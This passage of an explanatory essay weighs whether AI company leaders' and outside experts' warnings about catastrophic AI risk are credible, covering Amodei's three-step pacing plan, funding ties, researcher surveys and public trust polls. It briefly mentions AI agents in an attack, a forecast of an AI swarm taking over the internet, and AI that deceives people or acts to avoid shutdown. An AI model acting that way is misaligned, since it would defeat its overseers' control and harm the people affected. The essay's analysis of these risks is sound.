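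His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

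Amodei didn't propose stopping. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant the phrase to reassure, but a suspicious reader would be looking for just such a sign of commercial interest.

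Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI would bring in evaluators on the same terms. Musk replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman adopted one step, and Musk named no policy. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they had developed.

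Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis also supported the plan, while President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Some readers saw the essay as a marketing ploy, while others thought its plan didn't go nearly far enough.

### Three suspected motives

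In October 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, sorted suspicions about AI companies' warnings into three theories. Critics say companies warn about AI to advertise it, to distract people from the harm it already does, or to bring about regulatory capture. The theories make different predictions, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others.

If warnings are advertising, they work by suggesting that an AI powerful enough to end the world must also be able to do office work. We would then expect companies to warn more when they need money, talk mostly about how powerful their products are, and avoid saying anything that might reduce sales. The timing fits. Anthropic had confidentially filed the first papers for a stock-market listing, and Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was boasting of a potential market worth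 $30 trillion. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* adds that slowing down would also suit companies that were struggling to finance and build data centres. But timing is weak evidence, because leading AI companies seek money so often that almost any warning would come near a fundraising effort.

At least one investor's reaction fits less well with the idea that the warnings are advertisements aimed at investors. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, a technology investor, complained that Amodei's warnings had fuelled a backlash against data centres and asked him to be a more positive advocate for his industry, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*. The technology executives who dismissed talk of extinction also gave up the chance to advertise this way.

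The distraction theory predicts that a company will warn about the distant future when it is in trouble over present harms, and that lawmakers and the press will then give those harms less attention. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke this argument into premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and examined each one. One premise was that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had attracted the money and the worry followed. They also noted that more investment could fund work on present problems as well as future ones. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so this paper also comes from people with a stake.

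Amodei's essay only partly fits the theory. Its main example is an attack that had already happened, and GZERO Media mentions that Anthropic had recently disclosed that its AI had been used by Iran to attack American ships and by China to surveil Uyghurs. Those are present harms that embarrass the company. But the essay's opening list of risks, which covers loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, omits the biased decisions and invasions of privacy that critics usually mean when they complain of distraction. The experiments described later test whether warnings about extinction actually push such harms out of people's minds.

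A company seeking regulatory capture would be expected to ask for rules it already follows or can easily afford, and to resist any that would really hurt it. Its established competitors would probably agree, and its smaller ones would probably object. Karpf sees this pattern in Anthropic's record because Amodei wants governments to require the kind of testing and auditing his company already does. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects to Amodei's support for restricting open-source models and for letting the federal government block leading models that fail independent safety tests. It compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug maker could get through it.

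Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad preemption, meaning a federal law that would override states' AI laws. This is some evidence against regulatory capture as a motive, because a company seeking capture would normally prefer one friendly federal law to fifty sets of rules it couldn't control.

In August, Amodei had objected to what he called a Silicon Valley shorthand that equates regulation with capture. He said many people outside the industry think of regulation as something that restrains companies. David Sacks replied that rules often come about because rich industry groups talk governments into them. There are many examples of both kinds of regulation, so the general argument can't show what Amodei's own proposals would do.

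### Why not shut the company down?

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argued in *The Big Whine* that if the heads of AI companies really feared a catastrophe, they could simply shut their companies down. He compared them to a fertilizer manufacturer that discovers its product could give millions of people cancer, says so, and keeps making it. He granted that AI might conceivably lead to human extinction, but said that with his limited expertise he considered a nuclear war started by Trump much more likely.

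Baker suspected that the executives were really worried about smaller disasters, such as an AI system permanently destroying a bank's records or interfering with a city's traffic lights. Accidents like these wouldn't wipe out humanity, but they could bankrupt the company responsible and expose its managers to criminal charges. He therefore expected the companies to seek subsidies and protection from lawsuits.

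The fertilizer comparison works only if closing one company removes the danger. Closing a fertilizer factory takes its carcinogen off the market, but when an AI company closes, its competitors keep going and probably hire its staff. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, though critical of the industry, makes this point and argues that competition would defeat executives who wanted to stop. Amodei says that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

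So a sincere executive might well keep the company open, but so might an insincere one, and every company in the race can give the same excuse. Baker's test is therefore a poor way to tell them apart. Karpf uses a milder test. He believes Amodei is sincere, but observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. A delay would have been much less drastic than closing down, though a company that thinks it must stay in front to do any good could also find reasons not to wait.

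Baker's prediction about lawsuits is easier to check, because it concerns what companies ask for. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) named five principles for AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Protection from lawsuits isn't among them. That counts somewhat against Baker's theory, though companies can also ask for protection in private or when a bill is nearly finished.

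Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, was more struck by how quickly the rivals agreed. Within a day of the essay, men who agree on almost nothing had united behind the same rules, and he didn't think that would happen unless the deal was good for all of them. He singled out the requirement for embedded evaluators. A giant company has the lawyers and money to cope with it, but a start-up may not, so it could keep new competitors out. Kinzinger was careful to say that he believed AI could be dangerous and that he wasn't accusing anybody of staging the affair.

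His account makes the agreement sound more complete than it was, since Altman took up one step and Musk posted three words. We would also expect frightened executives to agree quickly. A company that fears the race but would lose too much by dropping out alone would welcome an offer to slow down together. Rivals who wanted to protect their position would welcome it too, so the speed of the agreement is weak evidence for either explanation. For the same reason, a listener shouldn't count Altman's and Musk's endorsements as two more independent warnings.

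The moat argument is stronger, but it depends on which companies the rule covers. Amodei's plan applies to companies at the frontier of AI, so an ordinary start-up would be exempt. It would most burden a challenger just reaching the frontier, the kind of company the leaders would most like to keep out.

Karpf worries about almost the opposite problem, that the evaluators would be too weak. Bank supervisors can do their job because a government has put them there and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company lets in voluntarily would work beside employees earning perhaps five times as much as they do, and he expects many evaluators to apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron. Kinzinger and Karpf could both be right, since a rule can be expensive for a newcomer to follow and still do little to restrain the leading companies.

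### The replies

Alexander considers all three suspicions clearly false. He first argues that experts with no company behind them are just as worried, citing Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and a survey of AI researchers discussed in the next section. He also mentions people who gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

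Outsiders such as Bengio give the same warning as Altman and Amodei. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't reveal much about why Altman or Amodei speak, because outsiders can be right about a danger that a company also finds useful to advertise. A listener who has already heard the warning from Bengio learns little more by hearing it from Altman, who could be responding to the same evidence or to his own interests. That weakens the case for letting developers lead on raising the alarm, although they still have special knowledge of what happened inside their own companies.

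Alexander's second argument is that these executives were worried about AI before they had AI companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2014 Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon". In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

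These dates make it very unlikely that the executives invented the fear to sell their products. But even when someone keeps a belief for ten years, a growing fortune can affect how often they mention it, what they leave out and which solutions seem sensible to them. In the 2015 post that Alexander quotes, Altman also hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and company founders usually see themselves as the good guys.

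Early belief and later self-interest may also have the same origin. Someone convinced in 2013 that AI would become enormously powerful had reason both to fear it and to go into the business. We should therefore expect to find sincere believers running these companies, but their sincerity doesn't rule out the influence of their interests.

Amodei's view of his own company shows how this can happen without deceit. He hopes to start what he calls a race to the top, in which competitors copy the leader's safety practices. In his November essay, he admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On that theory, what helps Anthropic's position often helps the world. An executive who believes this can honestly recommend rules that favour the company, as Karpf thinks Amodei does.

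Alexander's last argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, made a similar argument in September. He wrote that warnings about extinction had led politicians to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just when the companies needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations. He thought the warnings could hurt the planned stock-market listings, and that if this was marketing, it was a massive failure.

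Bad results don't prove good motives, because a marketing campaign can fail, but they do make companies less likely to continue one. The bigger problem with Kantrowitz's reply is that it is mainly about researchers such as Coxon, and a researcher's post may affect a company differently from an essay by its chief executive. A pause imposed by angry politicians would be expensive for the companies, so a slowdown they helped design might be the cheapest outcome still available once their staff had frightened the public. The reply is therefore a stronger defense of the researchers against the charge of marketing than of Amodei.

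Kantrowitz also noticed that whistleblowers have something to gain, including book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with groups that lobby against AI companies. He didn't think this made their warnings wrong, and an executive's stake doesn't make a warning wrong either. In the arithmetic at the start, the speaker who gained from alarm still slightly raised the listener's estimate of the danger. A speaker who warns just as often when there is no danger has a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the estimate at 20%. A warning would lower the estimate only if the speaker warned more often when the danger was absent. A bad motive is therefore a reason to ignore a warning and go back to the other evidence, but it isn't evidence of safety. Experiments discussed later, on speakers who argue against their own interests, test whether real audiences reason this way.

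A listener can also give some of a speaker's claims more weight than others. Amodei's admission that Anthropic had had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, deserves a good deal of weight because it was embarrassing. His forecast about a swarm taking over the internet deserves less because it supports the plan he was promoting. He also wanted governments to hold competitors to a step that Anthropic had already taken. Officials can judge that proposal by its likely effects, whoever makes it.

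In November Amodei added that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. Such sacrifices would make the company look more like the reluctant speaker if outsiders could confirm them and see how much it had given up. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate what it does in ways that are hard to see from outside.

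## How independent the outside experts are

A listener who discounts an executive's warning because of the executive's financial interests should also ask about a professor's. Academics need grants and computing power, non-profit researchers need donors, and many people in both groups have worked for a developer or may want to. Some outside experts have much weaker ties than others, and the ties don't all push them toward the same views.

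### Who pays them

Developers support outside research with money and access to their models. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI also gives approved researchers up to $1,000 in credits to use its models. Universities can't afford to train models as large as the leading ones, so academics who want to study how one works internally usually need the developer's cooperation.

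A company can influence outside experts without asking them for favourable results. A professor who hopes to renew a company grant may choose a question the company finds useful and avoid an awkward one, even if every resulting paper is honest. Future jobs can have the same effect, since a PhD student who hopes for an industry salary has a reason not to attack companies that might hire them.

METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and credits. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Refusing payment protects METR from the most obvious pressure, but it still needs companies to give it access, and a company that disliked one report could refuse to help with the next.

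Non-profit groups depend on donors, who often have firm views about AI. In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, with backers including Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, which fund a lot of work on social justice, helped Timnit Gebru start her institute. Neither Bengio nor Gebru had to change their mind to get the money, because donors look for people who already agree with them. This affects the public conversation even if no individual researcher is biased, because groups whose views have rich supporters hire more staff, publish more reports and get more invitations to speak.

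Outside experts also have audiences who expect certain views from them. Gary Marcus's readers come to him for scepticism about AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long campaigned on extinction risk and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both would disappoint many people if they said they had been wrong.

### The tobacco comparison

Tobacco is the best-known case of an industry paying for science. In 1954, when studies were linking smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette makers set up a committee to fund research. Many of the scientists it paid were respectable, and much of their work was sound. But a good deal of it was on other possible causes of disease, which helped the companies claim for decades that it was still an open question whether smoking caused cancer.

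In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero studied whether ties to the tobacco industry affected the conclusions of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 articles whose authors had such ties, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other 75. The quality of the articles didn't explain the difference.

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla argued in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that large technology firms fund universities in much the same way tobacco companies did. They said this money can buy a responsible public image, influence over universities' events and decisions, influence over what scientists choose to study, and a list of friendly academics to call on. They also found that more than half of the computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology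 firms.

That figure shows how common the ties are, but not whether they influence experts' views. Nobody has done a study of AI risk like Barnes and Bero's on passive smoking, and it would be harder to do. The tobacco companies all wanted scientists to reach the same conclusion. AI companies have wanted different ones, with Meta's executives dismissing talk of extinction while Anthropic's warned of it, so knowing that a professor has industry money doesn't tell us which view to expect. Technology firms also have a more ordinary reason to fund computer science than cigarette makers had to fund epidemiology, because they use the field's methods and hire its graduates.

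In other ways, the comparison with tobacco understates how hard it is to get and check independent judgments about AI risk. Epidemiologists could count deaths among smokers without a tobacco company's permission, and that evidence eventually settled the argument. Researchers need the developer's permission to study an unreleased AI model, and there is no record of past extinctions to show which experts were biased.

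### People who leave, and people who stay

Current and former employees of AI developers are the hardest to classify as insiders or outsiders. They know things that academics don't, and those who have left no longer answer to the company. But they may still own shares in it, be bound by contracts with it, or earn a living from their status as former employees.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff for a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said that he hadn't known about the threat to the shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back. Within days the company began releasing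 former staff from their promises.

Until then, silence from former OpenAI staff had been very weak evidence that they were happy with the company's safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was much stronger evidence that he was unhappy, because he couldn't have known then that OpenAI's reversal would remove the threat to his shares.

The following month, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid staff from criticizing them over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other ways of raising concerns had failed. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

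By July 2026 employees were writing about the speed of the whole industry, in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's essay appeared two months later under nearly the same title, so his opinion and the employees' are probably connected. Karpf (2026) argues in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that industry letters asking for voluntary slowdowns are unenforceable and assume that the industry should be in charge of restraining itself.

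Jacob Coxon gave up more than a signatory does. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that the 27-year-old had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, so his career hadn't depended on people being afraid of them. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press to sound sensible. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) adds that he accused both companies of playing down how powerful their systems might become. If he is right, the companies are understating the danger, not exaggerating it as some people suspect. Only an insider could report such private conversations, and outsiders can't check them.

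Karpf accepts that Coxon was sincere and left a very well-paid job, but predicted that he would probably have another one in AI safety within a week. Even if he did, a safety group's salary would probably not make up for shares in a company preparing to list on the stock market. The sacrifice is therefore good evidence that Coxon believed what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because someone equally convinced but wrong would have resigned too.

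Others agreed with him in public. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety non-profit, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term". The non-profit Palisade Research then published video interviews with 12 current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a report on the Czech technology site Smartmania, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who had signed the 2024 letter, put it at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the danger. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers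 to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

Palisade admits that the 12 people it interviewed aren't representative. It found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are over-represented. Thousands of other employees have neither resigned publicly nor given an interview. They may not be worried, may hope to help from inside, or may want to keep their jobs.

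### What researchers say when asked

Surveys can reach people who would never write a viral post. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, describes how AI Impacts conducted its survey. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. It got 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

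The survey asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. A year earlier, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

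In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses this survey to claim that experts without ties to big AI companies are "just as concerned" as those with them, and he describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably reached too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. But the Abdallas found that a professor with no company job may still have had company grants.

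The survey shows that serious concern is common among people who don't run AI companies, but it didn't compare them with the people who do, so it doesn't show that the two groups are equally concerned. In September 2025 Amodei said at an Axios event that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His wording was looser than the survey's, but on a rough comparison he is more worried than about three-quarters of the researchers. Evan Hubinger is also more worried than the typical respondent. His figure of more than 10% covers only the next decade, while the researchers' median of 10% has no time limit.

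Researchers have also tended to expect slower progress than the executives do. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the average expert with Amodei, who predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. But that gap has been shrinking. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one.

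Critics of these numbers usually point to the low response rate. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the previous round, from 2023, which had a response rate of 15%, one reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. In the most extreme case, everyone who ignored the latest invitation would put the risk below 10%. Even then, about 760 published AI researchers put it at 10% or higher, though they would be only about 4% of those invited. The real split is very unlikely to be that lopsided, because AI Impacts pays respondents, which should attract some people with no strong feelings, and most of the groups it compared in the 2023 round had replied at similar rates.

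Who is surveyed can still affect the results a great deal. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may have the opposite bias and include too many optimists about the field, since pessimists are less likely to make a career in it.

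Wording also changes the answers. When AI Impacts asked when every task could be automated, the typical answer was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about every occupation. AI Impacts therefore asks about important subjects in several ways, according to its *FAQ*. A 56-year gap between answers to two similar questions suggests that many respondents don't have a settled forecast.

Extinction looked like a minor concern when *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked a very different question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024, the researchers invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses, 77% from people at universities or research organisations. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. Another 4% named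 alignment and control, which the researchers counted separately, although many people who worry about extinction would describe the problem in those words.

Both results can be true, because someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of human extinction at some unknown date may still worry more about fraud this year. Similarly, 83% of the AI Impacts respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, while fewer than half were that concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

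The people running the surveys also have views, which may help explain why each team preferred its own question. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk, and argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future. They present their own 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's interest in speculative risks.

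*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports still higher numbers. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if people carried on as usual. But a $100 billion financial loss was enough to count as catastrophic, and that is far less severe than extinction. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and normally see the group's earlier answers before revising their own. This can correct mistakes, but it makes the final answers less independent. The experts gave the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators.

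These surveys all predate the Hugging Face attack. In a small October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% had favoured a slower pace and the same share a faster one. The two samples are too different to show a trend.

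### Why experts disagree

An AI expert's employer is a poor predictor of their views on catastrophic risk, at least in the one small survey that directly compares experts by employer. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

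| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, but safety researchers answered very differently from both groups. Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some see AI as a controllable tool, while others expect advanced AI to act as an agent with its own drives, such as self-preservation.

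The experts who worried least also knew least about safety research. Instrumental convergence is the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal, and 63% of the whole sample had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field concludes that better explanations might bring the two sides closer. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, so their worry may have led to their knowledge. The safety group also had about ten people at most, and most of them came through one Cambridge fellowship to which Field belonged.

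Experts with excellent information disagree too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities about whether AI that improves itself could set off runaway progress. The researchers were divided on how likely this was and how dangerous it would be.

Yann LeCun, the most eminent sceptic, believes the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks. He also runs an AI company worth $3 billion, as Astral Codex Ten points out. The company is trying to build AI on different principles from today's chatbots, which LeCun has long believed won't lead to human-level intelligence. If the public and investors came to believe chatbots were about to become dangerously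 capable, his company would look like a worse investment.

LeCun held his views on AI risk before he had his company, just as Altman and Amodei were worried about it before they had theirs. Anyone who accepts this as a defence of Altman and Amodei should accept it for LeCun. But he was working for Meta at the time, so he had commercial ties then too. Alexander calls Hinton and Bengio unaffiliated, but Hinton had only just left Google when he began his public warnings. He did give up a job by speaking up, whereas LeCun has never obviously lost one over his views.

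### One community

Karpf has a different reason for discounting agreement between insiders and outsiders. He is sure that the employees who warn of extinction mean it, but he argues that almost all of them belong to the same Rationalist community. This online movement is devoted to clearer thinking and has worried about superintelligence for many years. He writes that its members' careers, fortunes and love affairs are tied to the community, and that they have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. On this view, a company researcher and a non-profit researcher who both warn of extinction are not giving independent opinions.

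Some of the connections are documented. In 2017 OpenAI's safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano. That year Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Dustin Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers, that both lived in the same house as its head, Holden Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. AI Impacts also has links to the movement, and Grace's posts about its surveys appear on the movement's forums.

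Karpf exaggerates when he says that practically the whole AI safety community is Rationalist, and he offers no count to support it. Hinton and Bengio became known for neural network research long before the Rationalist movement existed. Karpf also claims that its members naturally don't want governments to regulate AI companies. Yet Jeffrey Ladish, one of the people Palisade interviewed, left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight.

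The surveys are a better test of Karpf's argument because they include many people with no ties to the movement. Most of Field's respondents didn't know one of the movement's central ideas, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should concern themselves with catastrophic risks. Half of the AI Impacts respondents put the risk of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. So the belief that the danger deserves serious attention is widespread outside the movement. Estimates like Irving's 50% or Kokotajlo's 80% are much less common there, and Karpf's objection is strong when applied to them.

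The same objection could apply to his own side. In a short post he relies on Adam Becker, Cal Newport, Ryan Broderick and Gary Marcus, who also write sceptically about the industry and its predictions. Their agreement with one another is no more independent than that of the people they criticise.

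## Whom the public says it trusts

Few people will read a 91-page report on what a company's AI agents did, so they rely on somebody else's account. Pollsters have often asked whom they would trust. American surveys usually put outside experts ahead of AI companies, but the lead can shrink to one percentage point when a pollster describes the experts differently. Most of the questions are also about who should build or regulate AI, rather than whom people would believe about its dangers.

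### Whom people would ask about AI safety

The survey closest to this subject came from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities ranked first in the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents said they trusted nobody.

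The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that a combined 69% chose international bodies or AI researchers at universities or non-profits, while companies and their leaders scored significantly lower. The 69% doesn't measure support for outside experts alone, because it seems to include people who chose only international bodies, many of which are run by governments.

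The institute has a stake in the result because it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Hardin (2026) announced the institute's call for the ban in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, under a headline that also cited a poll showing Americans don't want the technology.

The survey may also have made people warier. Respondents read descriptions of advanced AI that mentioned critics' warnings of significant or extreme risks, and they rated reasons not to develop it, including human extinction. If they answered the questions in the order the firm reports them, they had been thinking about catastrophe shortly before choosing whom to trust, which could make a university researcher look better than a company. But they had also rated the benefits, and 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts.

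Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of what AI can already do and divided them into three groups by score. The lowest-scoring 15% trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits. The highest-scoring 24% preferred university researchers, though 26% of this group would trust no one.

The test included questions about whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to avoid being shut down, which are two of the safety movement's main concerns. Someone who already followed warnings about AI would have found those questions easier, so the results don't show that people stop trusting companies once they understand AI. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to company involvement, much like the low scorers.

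Among people very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30% would trust no one for guidance, compared with about 20% of all adults. Replacing a company executive with a professor may do little to reach those who trust no one.

### The companies and their leaders

Public trust in AI companies is low. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm. Many also lacked confidence in the companies' ability to regulate themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

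The poll came days after Amodei had called for a slowdown, and 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies wanted one. Of all respondents, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. Since 73% worried that the companies weren't doing enough, at least 28% must have held that worry while also liking the idea of a slowdown. People can agree with a proposal without having much faith in whoever makes it. Experiments would be needed to test whether a more trusted speaker would persuade more people.

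Many people also suspect the companies' motives. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage the use of AI. Big majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they also wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks simpler. Two months earlier, CBS News (2026) had found that Americans didn't have much confidence in the companies to ensure AI was used appropriately. The May question was about why companies promote AI, so it doesn't show whether people also see their warnings as self-serving.

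Ratings of individual leaders look just as bad at first. CNBC and Generation Lab, which polls young people, asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. None won a majority's trust, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best with 35%, followed by Altman with 31%, Musk with 30% and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta with 29%. Amodei had 24%. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir came last.

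Amodei's low score in the poll doesn't show that warning people about AI fails to earn their trust. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports that 75% did not trust him, which leaves almost nobody undecided. Many of those young people had probably never heard of him, since he got far less news coverage than Altman in Carma's count. Someone who has to say whether they trust a stranger with a powerful technology may reasonably say no.

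Amodei did better than Altman in a different kind of poll. The research firm co/efficient contacted 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline from 2 to 4 May 2026. It published the results with Veleonis, a consultancy that advises business leaders on public opinion and so benefits when companies worry about how the public sees them. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives each leader's net rating, which is the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. Nadella's was −3, Amodei's −33, Altman's −51 and Zuckerberg's −66.

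CNBC's poll asked people to choose between trust and distrust, which hurts little-known leaders because people who don't recognise a name tend to choose distrust. Being little known helps a leader in co/efficient's poll, which uses a net rating. People with no opinion count for neither side, and this pulls the leader's score towards zero. Neither poll can therefore show whether the public prefers Amodei to Altman.

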